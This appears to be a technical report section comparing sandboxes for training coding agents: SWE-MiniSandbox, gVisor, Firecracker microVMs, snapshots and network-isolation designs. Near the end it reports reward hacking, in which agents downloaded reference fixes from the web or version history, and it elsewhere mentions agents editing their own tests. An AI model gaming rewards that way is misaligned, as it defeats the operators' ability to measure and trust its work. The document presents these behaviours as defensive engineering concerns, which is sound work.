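Most of the storage savings come from replacing images. A SWE-bench image holds a large part of an operating system and its own Python installation. SWE-MiniSandbox shares one set of Python installations among all tasks and stores each task's packages in a compressed archive, typically about 100 MB before compression. This reduced storage from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, and from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for SWE-smith, a training collection of 50,000 tasks. The SWE-smith comparison somewhat favors SWE-MiniSandbox, because only about 20,000 of those tasks worked with the default installation commands, and Yuan and colleagues dropped the rest from training.

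With 128 sandboxes running in parallel, set-up took about 24 seconds, against 89 for Docker. Models trained in the two systems improved by similar amounts. The speed advantage depended on how heavily each machine was loaded:

| Parallel sandboxes | Machines | Set-up time, Docker | Set-up time, SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s |
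| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s |

At 256 sandboxes on one machine, the processors and disk couldn't keep up, and whole rollouts took 551 seconds, compared with 431 with Docker. Even with this light form of isolation, opening the terminal and setting up the namespace, mounts and `chroot` took over a third of the set-up time in a run with 128 sandboxes.

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method scales "without sacrificing isolation", but in their limitations section they describe the boundary as lighter than a container's and less suitable for untrusted or potentially malicious code. Model-written code that nobody has read is untrusted almost by definition, even if it is unlikely to be malicious.

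The script from the earlier example would do more damage in SWE-MiniSandbox, which does not set up a control group for each sandbox. Nothing in the design would stop the growing list at 8 GiB. In the experiments, Docker's containers ran on a separate server, but SWE-MiniSandbox's sandboxes ran on the same machine as the graphics processors, so a program using too much memory could have disturbed the training run.

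A deletion that started at `/` could also reach files outside the sandbox. Besides its private copies, each sandbox mounts host directories such as `/root` and `/mnt`, and the Python installations shared by all the sandboxes. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether those mounts are read-only. If they are writable, one bad script could break Python for every attempt on the machine.

The simpler environment also affected scores. Yuan and colleagues couldn't get nine SWE-bench Verified tasks to work properly and counted them as passed, and left out individual tests from several others. When they graded the same patches in both systems, SWE-MiniSandbox passed 7 more patches from one model and 11 more from another. They estimate that scores may be distorted by at most three percentage points, and recommend keeping containers for tasks that need stronger guarantees from the system.

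## How does gVisor stand between a program and the host kernel?

Programs in an ordinary container make their system calls directly to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between them. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers the system calls of everything in the sandbox. gVisor's runtime, runsc, can replace runc in Docker and Kubernetes, so operators can keep their existing task images. The Codex team chose gVisor in 2021 for its separation from the host.

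### Opening a file

When a Python script in the sandbox opens `/workspace/data.csv`, Python makes a system call, which gVisor intercepts before the host's kernel can carry it out. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes the default method. gVisor redirects the call using a seccomp filter, the same mechanism Docker uses to refuse particular calls. The filter stops the call, and the kernel sends the script's process a signal, for which gVisor has already installed a handler. The handler writes the request into memory that the process shares with the Sentry, which then takes over.

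The Sentry looks up the file name in its own records. Unlike a seccomp filter, it can safely read that name because, as gVisor's *Security Model* explains, the program's own request never reaches the host kernel.

Some files exist only inside the Sentry. It provides its own `/proc`, the directory that describes running processes, and often its own `/tmp`, so it can open those files itself. But `data.csv` comes from the task image, which is on the host. In gVisor's original design the Sentry can't open host files, so it sends a request to the Gofer, a helper process with slightly more privileges. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor, the kernel's reference to an open file.

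The Sentry keeps this descriptor and gives the script a number from its own table. When the script reads the file, the Sentry makes a separate read call to the host and returns the data. A newer mode, directfs, is on by default and is faster because the Sentry opens the container's files itself.

The Sentry can handle many system calls without the host. If a program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own list of processes, which don't appear in the host's list. An operator can check that gVisor is running by using `dmesg`, which normally prints the kernel's log. In gVisor it prints invented messages, such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

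### The limits on the Sentry

The Sentry is a program on the host, so a bug in it could let the sandboxed code take it over. gVisor therefore puts a second seccomp filter around the Sentry. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, found that this filter allowed 53 of about 350 host calls. Docker's default filter allows most of the 350. The Sentry's filter normally refuses calls that start another program or connect to a network address. The Sentry also has few capabilities and its own user and mount namespaces.

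This strict filter applies only to the Sentry, and the developers know which system calls the Sentry needs. The same filter would break most coding agents if it applied to them directly. Under gVisor, the agent can still start programs and open connections because the Sentry carries out those operations with its own code.

gVisor's developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to break out. They wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the language of the Linux kernel.

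### Two ways to intercept calls

gVisor calls the part that intercepts system calls a platform. gVisor's *Platform Guide* lists two that the project still supports, Systrap and KVM. Systrap is the signal-based method described above, and replaced an older and slower platform, ptrace, as the default in mid-2023.

Sending a signal for every system call takes time, so Systrap avoids the signal for some repeated calls. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, programs often make a system call with two adjacent instructions: a five-byte one that loads the call's number and a two-byte one that makes the call. The first time Systrap handles such a call, it can replace the seven bytes with a jump to gVisor's own code. Later calls from the same place then skip both the filter and the signal. When Systrap was released, it didn't have this optimization on ARM processors.

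The KVM platform uses Linux's support for virtual machines, with the Sentry acting as the guest operating system. It is usually the fastest choice on a physical machine but slows down inside a virtual machine, which is what most cloud customers rent. Systrap can run inside a virtual machine without special hardware support, so it avoids one of the obstacles that kept Amazon from using microVMs for Sandman.

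### The network stack

gVisor also has its own network stack, the code that splits data into packets and keeps track of connections. When a program calls `socket`, the Sentry creates the socket in its own memory. The host only receives and delivers packets through a virtual network card, so the operator can still filter them from outside.

This keeps sandboxed programs away from another large part of the host kernel. In gVisor's default mode, for example, the `socket` call that exposed the kernel's cryptography flaw in 2026 would have gone to the Sentry instead of the host kernel.

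An operator can switch to the host's network stack for speed. In 2020, this raised the number of host system calls the Sentry could make from 53 to 68. gVisor's *Production guide* suggests the option for "semi-trusted" applications, but code that nobody has read doesn't fit that description well.

### Which harms gVisor stops

gVisor mainly protects the host against kernel bugs that a program can trigger with an unusual call or argument. It could also have prevented the DeepSeek accident in which a text search crashed the kernel, if the file responsible was one that the Sentry replaces with its own version. If a search crashes the Sentry instead, that sandbox ends, but the host and the other sandboxes can continue. System settings are safer too. Even a program with permission to change the date changes only the sandbox's clock.

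gVisor gives a program less direct control over the host kernel, but it didn't reduce the amount of kernel code in use in tests by Anjali and colleagues. They recorded which lines of the Linux kernel ran during processor, network, memory and file-writing tests. Programs without isolation used 63,163 lines, programs in containers 90,595, and programs in gVisor 91,161. These were ordinary workloads, and the counts don't show how much of that code an attacker could have misused.

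The faulty clean-up script from the previous section would do as much damage in gVisor as in Docker. It could still delete the project and empty `/data/results.csv`, because gVisor lets programs change the files in their own sandbox and in any host folder the operator has mounted as writable. The growing list would again keep growing until it reached the memory limit, since gVisor relies on control groups to protect against resource exhaustion.

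Those limits work normally, but a monitoring tool may misreport the sandbox's memory use. According to gVisor's *Resource Model*, the host kernel counts the sandboxed program's memory as shared memory instead of the usual "anonymous" memory. A tool that tracks only anonymous memory could therefore show very little use just before the sandbox runs out of memory.

gVisor also doesn't judge network traffic. If the operator lets a sandbox reach a package server, a program can download from it, overload it with requests, or send it a secret that it found in a file.

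### What it costs

Calculations run at almost full speed because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. The same is true of accessing memory the program already has, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*. gVisor adds overhead when the program needs something from the kernel.

Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, measured that overhead on the KVM platform of the time:

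| Operation | runc | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system call, answered by the Sentry alone | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs |
| The same call, with help from the host's kernel | – | 5.96 µs |
| The same call, with help from the Gofer | – | 45.5 µs |
| Opening and closing a file in the Sentry's memory | 2.4 µs | 28.4 µs |
| Opening and closing a file on the host | 2.4 µs | 518 µs |

Opening a host file was 216 times slower in gVisor than in runc. Large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and memory allocation took 2.5 times as long. Importing a Python module from the host usually took two to four times as long, but when the module was in the Sentry's memory, gVisor was sometimes faster than runc. Coding agents import modules every time they run a test, so where a project's packages are stored could greatly affect how fast the tests run.

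Creating and removing a container took about 1.1 seconds with gVisor and 1.0 with runc. On some platforms, starting a process inside a running gVisor sandbox also requires an extra process on the host to provide the new process's memory, and this extra process counts towards the sandbox's process limit.

Most of these numbers are out of date because they predate Systrap, and the project hasn't published a full replacement. Its *Performance Guide* still uses the ptrace platform for most tests. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) asked on the project's mailing list why his disk measurements, which showed gVisor five to six times faster than runc, didn't match the guide's. Zach Koopmans replied for the project that the guide was about six years old and needed a refresh, and that something was wrong with Junior's result too.

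A slightly newer measurement isolates the time that interception adds. gVisor (2021) published results from the Chinese payments company Ant, in which a request for the process number took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux and 830 on gVisor's KVM platform. This relative slowdown is a worst case, because the call itself does almost no work.

The project's current advice, which gives no figures, is that file access usually slows down most, networking comes second, and work limited by the processor slows down little or not at all. Bogomolov's examples fit that order. Video encoding makes few system calls, while compiling a large C++ library makes many, mostly to read and write files. Coding tasks are often closer to the compiling example, since they compile code, install packages and open thousands of small source files.

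### Missing and different behavior

The Sentry imitates Linux, so a program can't use a kernel feature that the gVisor developers haven't implemented. In 2019, Young and colleagues found that gVisor supported 211 of 319 system calls. A supported call can also behave slightly differently than it does on Linux, which is harder to detect than a missing call. In reinforcement learning, such a difference may make a correct solution fail and give the model the wrong reward.

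*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this problem. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. Tan, Liu and Chen are engineers who maintain its internal container systems, and their article appears on the gVisor project's own site, so it comes from satisfied users. It reports many failures but no speed measurements.

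Tencent wanted to protect the host's kernel better without maintaining a separate guest kernel for every sandbox. gVisor fitted Tencent's existing Docker and Kubernetes systems and could run inside ordinary virtual machines. Tan and colleagues considered microVMs more expensive, because microVMs would have needed bare-metal hosts, and found gVisor easier to combine with graphics processors. The AI company Reflection AI, however, has partly moved away from gVisor.

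### How Tencent looked for incompatible tasks

Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 tasks from ten collections in both runc and gVisor. They kept the logs and exit codes, removed differences caused by random output or a faulty environment, and looked at the tasks that failed only in gVisor. A language model read the logs and source code and proposed a cause. Engineers corrected gVisor, the test, or the environment, depending on the cause, and reran the task. The model examined thousands of cases, and the team reviewed more than a hundred of them in depth.

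The team needed to run everything in runc first because about 13% of tasks failed there too, and it could otherwise have blamed gVisor for those failures. The table gives the share of tasks that passed in five of the collections and in all ten together.

| Collection | Tasks | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
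| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100% | 99.60% | 100% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The fixes recovered about 1.7% of all tasks, or nearly 1,300. Many failures came from a few projects, so one correction could repair hundreds of tasks. The scores on Multi-SWE-RL were low instead because Tencent was still adapting its test software to that collection.

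Tan and colleagues conclude that switching from runc to gVisor barely reduces correctness. Their totals support this on average, but gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out. After the fixes, about 94 more SWE-rebench tasks passed under gVisor than under runc, and about 65 fewer Multi-SWE-RL tasks did. A stronger sandbox can't fix an incorrect program, so the extra passes probably come from unreliable tests or differences between the runs. Some of the failures could have the same causes.

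### Typical failures and fixes

Tencent's engineers discovered one of the most wasteful bugs through unusually busy machines rather than a failed test. They found that tmux, the program that kept each agent's terminal open, was using 96.6% of a processor core, compared with almost nothing in runc. The cause was gVisor's handling of `poll`, a system call with which a program waits for activity on several files or connections. Linux writes the result in one field of the program's request, but gVisor also changed a second field. This made a library that tmux relies on fail to remove closed connections from its list, so `poll` kept returning immediately. After the fix, tmux's processor use fell to zero.

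The tests for Syncthing, a file-synchronization program, exposed two gaps in gVisor. It lacked `copy_file_range`, a system call for copying part of a file, which made 16 tests fail. It also didn't notify programs when another program emptied an existing file, so another test timed out waiting. Tencent's engineers added both features. Other projects failed because gVisor lacked small information files they needed under `/proc` or `/sys`, which were usually easy to add. Interactive terminals also had several faults. For example, they still sent interrupt signals after a program had turned them off.

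Some failures that seemed to come from gVisor were caused by the projects' own build commands or tests. An Android project used a single command in the build tool Gradle to delete old files and run tests in parallel, so one part of the build sometimes wrote to a directory while another was deleting it. gVisor's slower system calls made this collision more likely, but the command also failed in five of seven runs under runc. Splitting it into two commands solved the problem. A test for the website generator Jekyll failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on the random order of the tests. It happened to pass in runc and fail in gVisor.

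Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor. For timing-sensitive tasks, Tan and colleagues recommend changing the task, for example by separating Gradle's steps or running fewer parts of a CMake build at once.

### Google's training example

Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* gives a complete small configuration for training with gVisor on GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service. The example uses GRPO with four attempts per prompt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one SWE-bench task from the Django web framework.

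The model runs on a graphics processor outside the sandbox and writes a shell script to repair the bug. A worker program claims one of ten gVisor sandboxes that the system started in advance. Google says claiming one takes under 200 milliseconds. Each sandbox has two processors and 4 GiB of memory. The script runs as an ordinary user, without any capabilities, and has 60 seconds to finish.

The network is much less restricted. The guide's policy blocks only the cloud metadata service's address. It applies to sandboxes with a certain label, but the guide's sandbox template doesn't set that label, so an operator would have to check that the policy takes effect. The router that passes commands to the sandboxes accepts requests without authentication, and the policy doesn't stop a sandbox from contacting it. Amazon found a similar weakness in Sandman's helper program.

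The reward is also only a placeholder. A script gets 1.0 if it exits with code zero and 0.1 if it fails, and the example never runs Django's tests. A script containing only the command `true`, which does nothing and exits with code zero, would get 1.0 even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

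## What does a Firecracker microVM add, and what does it require?

gVisor protects the host's kernel by imitating Linux, and some programs fail because the imitation is incomplete. A microVM gives each sandbox a real Linux kernel instead, and relies on the processor to confine it. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open-source software in 2018, is a program for running microVMs. AWS built it for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers on shared machines.

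### How a processor confines a kernel

A kernel normally controls the whole machine, but processors with hardware virtualization have a separate guest mode in which a kernel runs without that control. The guest kernel and its programs execute most of their instructions directly on the processor, so calculations run at nearly full speed. If the guest tries to use a device or do anything else that would affect the real machine, the processor pauses it and returns control to the host.

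The processor also restricts which memory the guest can access. The guest kernel manages what looks like a computer's entire physical memory, but the processor translates every address once more, using a table that only the host can change. The table covers only the memory the host has assigned to this guest, so a faulty guest kernel can overwrite its own data but has no address for the host's memory or another sandbox's.

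*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why AWS wanted microVMs for Lambda. A strict system-call filter breaks many programs, since a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls. Programs in a microVM can make all of these calls because they go to the guest kernel, which AWS treats as untrusted, like the programs themselves.

### Firecracker's parts

KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualization features. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the rest of the computer, such as disks and network cards.

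Many systems use QEMU as the monitor. It has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can emulate over 40 devices. Firecracker does the same job with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The only Firecracker devices Agache and colleagues list are a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of an old keyboard controller. Firecracker also has vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, and later versions added a few more devices. The "micro" in microVM refers to this small monitor. As Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* points out, a 10 GB Ubuntu image running under Firecracker is still a microVM.

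When a Python script in a microVM opens and reads `/workspace/data.csv`, the guest kernel handles both system calls. If the file's contents aren't in its memory yet, the guest kernel writes a request for numbered disk blocks to memory it shares with Firecracker, then signals that the request is ready. The processor leaves guest mode, and Firecracker asks the host's kernel to read those blocks from the file that stores the virtual disk, so the host's kernel never processes the name `data.csv`. Firecracker places the data in the guest's memory, and the guest kernel passes it to the script.

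gVisor has to intercept every system call, whereas a microVM loses time mainly when the guest uses a device. In the 2020 tests, a small disk read took 49 microseconds longer in Firecracker than on the physical machine.

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. A program in the guest that exploited a bug in Firecracker could take over that process. A companion program, the jailer, limits the damage using the same Linux features that confine containers. Before the guest boots, the jailer uses `chroot` to move Firecracker into a nearly empty directory, gives it separate process and network namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. In 2020 this filter allowed 24 system calls, with restrictions on their arguments, and 30 device-control operations.

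The monitor and the jailer both need security updates. In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reported a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported that a guest program running as root could crash Firecracker, or possibly run code on the host, by changing a virtual device's settings after the device had started, which an ordinary coding mistake is very unlikely to do.

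*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox for coding agents that runs Firecracker with its default seccomp filter but without the jailer.

### Which harms a separate kernel stops

If DeepSeek's text search had run in a microVM, the special file that crashed the kernel would have belonged to the guest, so the search could have crashed only its own sandbox.

Programs in a microVM can also mount disks, load kernel modules and change system settings or the date without affecting other sandboxes, whereas a host has to forbid these actions in a container. This is useful for command-line benchmarks whose tasks involve system administration.

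The script with the growing list would use up the guest's memory, and the guest kernel would kill it. The host doesn't need a control group for this, because the guest's memory has a fixed size. But operators can allocate guests more memory in total than the machine has, and many guests growing at once could then exhaust the host's memory. Agache and colleagues tested allocating more than 20 times the machine's real memory and processor capacity, and used up to 10 times in production.

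A virtual disk has a fixed size too, so a program that writes files endlessly fills only that disk. This doesn't help if the host records the program's printed output elsewhere, as DeepSeek's platform did. Firecracker 1.16, released in June 2026, added an optional limit on how fast a guest can write to its serial console, whose output goes to the host. The same release fixed a bug that let a guest make Firecracker use too much of the host's memory, so a control group around the Firecracker process remains a useful second limit. Firecracker can also limit each guest's disk and network traffic so one busy sandbox doesn't slow the others.

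The faulty script could still delete the project. Firecracker doesn't let a guest mount a folder from the host, which rules out the operator's original mistake with `/data/results.csv`. Its developers offer only virtual disks because file-system code is large and complex, and they wanted to expose less of it. But if the operator put the only copy of the file on a writable virtual disk, the script would still empty it.

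A separate kernel also doesn't stop an agent from editing its own tests, reading a password in the task image or sending data over an open network, and it doesn't clean up between runs. AWS normally reuses a Lambda microVM for the same customer function, and Agache and colleagues give an example function whose counter rises with each call because its memory survives.

AWS takes further precautions against side-channel attacks, in which one guest infers another's secrets from details such as timing. For example, it turns off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Side-channel attacks take deliberate work, so an operator concerned only with accidents could reasonably skip these precautions. Agache and colleagues accept that less demanding users may skip them.

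### Start-up time and memory overhead

The 2020 figures are still widely quoted. Firecracker's current specification sets the same limits for start-up and memory, for a microVM with two processors and 256 MiB of memory. A Browserbase company blog post gives the same creation rate, but this is probably the old figure rather than a new measurement.

| Measure | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Current figure |
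|---|---|---|
| Time until the guest starts its first process | Under 125 ms | At most 125 ms (Firecracker) |
| Firecracker's own memory use per microVM | Under 5 MB; about 3 MB measured | At most 5 MiB (Firecracker) |
| MicroVMs created per second on one host | Up to 150 | 150 (Browserbase) |

The start-up figure is for a very small system. In the 2020 tests, a network card added about 20 ms, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 ms, partly because it checked for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A coding sandbox also has to get its task image and start its helper program. Ghosh's full test of Tracekit Box took 28.5 seconds to download an image, boot a microVM and run 13 checks.

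Even a creation time of 125 ms was too slow for some Lambda requests, so AWS keeps a few microVMs booted in advance. The average number it needs is the creation rate multiplied by the creation time. At 125 ms each, eight creations per second require 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare microVM.

In 2020, Firecracker's disk and network performance was much weaker than the host machine's. It handled about 13,000 small disk reads per second, while the hardware could handle 340,000, because it processed them one at a time. Network transfers reached about 15 gigabits per second, against 44 on the host. The developers expected to improve disk performance, so the disk figures are a poor guide to current versions. In Firecracker's specification, they promise more than 95% of the physical machine's speed for calculations, but note that they have yet to add an automatic test for this.

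### Starting from a snapshot

A snapshot lets an operator skip most of the start-up work. Firecracker's first version deliberately had no snapshots, according to LWN, because Lambda's programs were short-lived. AWS added them later, mainly because preparing a program often takes much longer than booting the microVM.

The operator boots one microVM, starts the programs that every copy will need, such as a database, and waits until they are ready. The operator then pauses the microVM, and Firecracker writes the guest's memory to one file and the state of its processors and virtual devices to another. The operator has to save the virtual disks separately.

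To create a copy of a microVM, a new Firecracker process loads the saved processor and device state. According to Firecracker's documentation, the process maps the saved memory file into memory, so the host loads each page (a small block, usually 4 KiB) only when the guest first uses it. When the guest changes a page, the host's kernel gives that microVM its own version of the page and leaves the file unchanged, which is called copy-on-write. The guest's programs continue from the instruction at which they stopped. The operator has to keep the memory file for as long as any copy is running.

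*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) compares startup times in Lambda. Booting took about 200 ms, and loading and preparing a customer's program took from 20 ms to 60 seconds. Restoring a snapshot could take as little as 4 ms, but this best case leaves much of the work for later, since the guest still has to wait for each memory page it uses.

Copies of a microVM also share less memory than one might expect from copy-on-write. *Aquifer* (2026) examined snapshots of nine cloud functions and found that a restored microVM writes to almost every page it touches. Each copy therefore soon needs its own version of nearly all the memory it uses, and the saving comes mostly from pages it never touches.

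In reinforcement learning, all eight attempts in a GRPO group could start from one snapshot with the project's dependencies already loaded. Each attempt would still need its own writable disk.

### When the copies are too much alike

A snapshot also copies state that should differ between microVMs. Many programs take a random seed from the kernel when they start, then generate their own random numbers from it. If a snapshot contains such a program, every copy produces the same sequence. Randomized tests could then choose the same inputs in all eight attempts, and the operator might mistake this for consistent behavior by the model.

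Brooker and colleagues mainly worry about cryptography, which can fail completely if two machines use the same supposedly random value. They also discuss duplicate identifiers, which can corrupt data or make logs misleading. In a training system, one attempt's result could overwrite another's if both were stored under the same identifier. Programs also often wait a random time before repeating a failed request, so that they don't all try again together. Identical copies would choose the same delay, so a thousand sandboxes could send requests to a package server at once.

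Existing network connections may also fail, because the server at the other end expects one client, not several copies of it. *#snapsafety*, a FOSDEM talk on the problem, mentions that two copies on one network can also conflict by having the same network settings.

On some hosts, restoring a snapshot also made the guest's monotonic clock, which programs use to measure elapsed time, jump forward by the snapshot's age. If a program started a 60-second timer just before the snapshot was taken and was restored an hour later, it could report a timeout as soon as it resumed. Firecracker 1.16 fixed this, and operators who want the clock to move forward now have to request it. Without that or some other correction, the guest's date may be behind the real one.

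The most widely supported remedy is the Virtual Machine Generation ID (VMGenID), which Microsoft introduced in 2012. Firecracker writes a new 16-byte random value into the guest's memory at each restore and notifies the guest kernel. Linux mixes the value into its random-number generator, so copies then get different random numbers from the kernel. Linux has supported this since version 5.18 on systems that describe their devices in one format, and since 6.10 on those that use another. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) calls the method "slightly racy" because a program may ask for a random number before the kernel has processed the notification.

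Until version 1.16, Firecracker also gave the VMGenID device the wrong hardware name for guest kernels older than 6.10, so those kernels didn't connect to it properly. They could therefore produce repeated random numbers even if they supported VMGenID.

VMGenID alone doesn't repair programs that keep their own random-number generators. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* says the project tries to prevent the problem only for the kernel's interfaces. Brooker and colleagues proposed two ways to extend the protection. In the first, a program could mark the memory that holds its generator's state, and the guest kernel would erase that memory before the snapshot. If the program found the memory empty after a restore, it would get a new seed. Erasing marked memory also keeps passwords and keys out of the saved file. Alternatively, the kernel could provide a counter that changes at each restore,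 and programs could check it to know when to replace their seeds and identifiers. AWS engineers later extended VMGenID to notify programs as well, but a program still has to respond.

For a training system, it may be simpler to take the snapshot before starting any program that generates random numbers or identifiers. A Python process started after the restore gets its seed from the guest kernel, which VMGenID protects.

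### What a microVM requires

Firecracker needs access to KVM on a Linux host. AWS provides this by running Firecracker directly on physical machines. An operator who rents virtual machines needs a provider that allows nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Nesting usually slows device requests.

The operator also has to maintain a second kernel. Agache and colleagues recommend a small guest kernel (4 MB compressed) with almost no drivers. It boots quickly, but the operator has to include any feature a task needs in advance. Ghosh's system always uses the same tested kernel version and verifies the downloaded file. The operator has to install security updates in the guest as well as on the host, and then make new snapshots, because each existing snapshot contains the old kernel already running.

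Docker images also need conversion, since Firecracker requires a disk. Tracekit Box merges an image's layers, adds its helper program and writes the result as a disk image, which it saves for reuse. The guest can read this disk but not change it. Changes made outside the workspace are held in memory, so they are lost when the microVM shuts down.

Memory is harder to share between microVMs than between containers. The host allocates physical memory to a guest only as the guest uses it, but doesn't automatically get it back when a program inside finishes. A coding agent's sandbox mostly waits for the model, and a microVM keeps its memory while it waits. This matters because memory makes up roughly 40% of a typical server's purchase cost, according to Agache and colleagues. Firecracker 1.14, released in December 2025, let users add memory to a running microVM. It also let guests report unused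 memory to the host, but the developers don't yet recommend that feature for production.

Firecracker supports few devices, which rules out some tasks. Its developers removed GPU support from the code they started with, so it is a poor choice for an agent that has to write and test GPU code. Otherwise, compatibility seems good. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in a microVM, except programs that needed particular hardware.

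### Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor

Firecracker replaces QEMU, not Docker or Kubernetes. It starts a virtual machine but doesn't manage task images or choose which host runs a sandbox. Kata Containers, an open-source runtime, connects virtual machine software such as Firecracker to container tools, so a Kubernetes operator can request an ordinary container and get one inside a virtual machine.

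When Kubernetes requests a container, Kata starts a virtual machine with its own kernel. A helper program inside the virtual machine starts the container's processes, using the guest kernel's namespaces and control groups. Kata passes commands and output between Kubernetes and the helper, so existing task images and most management tools still work. The host still needs access to KVM.

Kata originally used QEMU and can also use Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. Cloud Hypervisor, another small monitor written in Rust, shares much of its code with Firecracker. It supports more devices than Firecracker, can add processors and memory to a running machine, and can run Windows. In the 2020 tests, it used about 13 MB of memory per microVM, compared with 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU. It booted about as fast as Firecracker, and both booted faster than QEMU.

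The processor enforces the same boundary with all three monitors, but the monitors differ in how much code could contain a bug that lets a guest escape, and in what they share with the guest. Kata commonly shares host folders so that containers can use them as usual. If the operator mounts a writable host folder at `/data`, the faulty script can empty `results.csv` again, even though the guest has its own kernel.

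### AWS Lambda MicroVMs

AWS also rents out Firecracker sandboxes directly through Lambda MicroVMs, a 2026 service. Customers don't need physical machines or access to KVM. AWS lists reinforcement learning among the uses, with a fresh environment for every run.

The customer uploads the code and a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image. AWS builds the image, starts the program and, once the program is ready, takes a snapshot. For each sandbox request, AWS then restores a microVM from that snapshot. The customer sends commands to the microVM over HTTPS and ends it when the run is over.

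AWS can suspend an idle microVM, keeping its memory and disk, and resume it when a request arrives. This could reduce the cost of a sandbox that is waiting for a model, if the wait is long enough. A microVM can also use up to four times its normal resources during busy periods, so the customer doesn't have to pay for peak capacity all the time.

The service requires authentication for incoming connections, a check that Sandman's command helper originally lacked. The customer chooses whether programs can reach the public internet or a private network, so a careless choice could still expose other systems.

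Customers also have to deal with the problem of identical copies. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises them to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM starts. They can provide a `/run` hook, code that AWS calls at that point, to replace any that the snapshot already contains. AWS also supplies a version of OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, modified to work safely with snapshots, but customers who build from a different base image have to install it separately.

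## What does cutting the network stop, and what does it break?

A microVM can fully protect its host and still let a program's mistakes damage another machine over the network. Suppose an agent working on a web project finds a database password in the settings file and runs the project's reset command to get a clean start. The command connects to a live database and deletes its records. The host and the other sandboxes are unharmed, and the runtime has worked correctly, because it is designed to deliver network traffic.

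Operators therefore have to decide separately what a sandbox may contact. UK AISI treats the network as one of three axes of isolation, alongside the tools a model can use and the protection of the host. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection AI's language model Beam, describes a network policy that works the same way for gVisor sandboxes and microVMs.

Reflection AI restricts network access partly because agents can harm outside systems, either by what they do or by the number of requests they send. Beam's main reinforcement learning run produced over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, roughly 40 per second. A large package registry could easily handle one download per rollout, but that traffic might overload a small project's website.

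The other reason to cut the network is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the operator didn't intend. Many coding tasks come from public projects that have since fixed the bug, so the answer is on the web. In *LEGO-RL*, agents downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of cases before the developers blocked this.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), an account of training coding agents, cites a separate audit that used a language model to look for reward hacks in 731 attempts. The audit attributed 57% of the hacks to finding the accepted fix on the web and copying it, and 9% to finding it in the project's bundled version history. When the auditors closed both routes, one leading model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. They closed the routes together, so the fall doesn't show how much the network alone contributed.

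### Five designs, from strict to loose

| Design | Harms it stops | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No network interface | All contact with other machines, in both directions | Anything that downloads during the run, needs an outside server for its tests, or has to call a model from inside the sandbox |
| All outgoing traffic dropped | Any contact that the sandbox starts, including leaks and downloads of answers | The same tasks |
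| Internal package mirror only | Contact with the public internet | Tasks that need a package or version the mirror lacks, or a website |
| List of permitted destinations | Contact with every site not on the list | Tasks that need an unlisted site, and programs that can't use the proxy |
| Open access with logging | None, though the log may show afterwards what happened | None because of the policy, but outside servers can fail or limit requests |

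A sandbox without an external network interface still has loopback, which lets programs on the same machine communicate, so a test can start a web server and send it requests. The training system needs another way to deliver commands from outside, such as Docker's `exec` command or Firecracker's vsock channel.

This design also depends on where the agent software runs. Sandman keeps it outside the sandbox, along with the calls to the model. LEGO-RL runs all of it inside, so the sandbox has to reach the model server. *Arctic-SWE* describes a policy that blocks almost all direct outgoing traffic but makes a similar exception for a tunnel back to the trainer.

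The two strictest designs fail fewer tasks if the operator supplies in advance what a run would otherwise download. LEGO-RL mounts the agent software read-only, which took 0.51 seconds in a test, compared with 7.82 seconds to install it in each sandbox. It also packages the libraries and tools that grading needs, so the reward no longer depends on an outside server, although verification took longer with the packaged tools (3.81 seconds) than without them (2.72 seconds).

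Some tasks start several containers inside the sandbox, which normally requires downloading their images from a registry. For Beam, Reflection AI provides those images from the host as read-only volumes, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the registry or a password for it.

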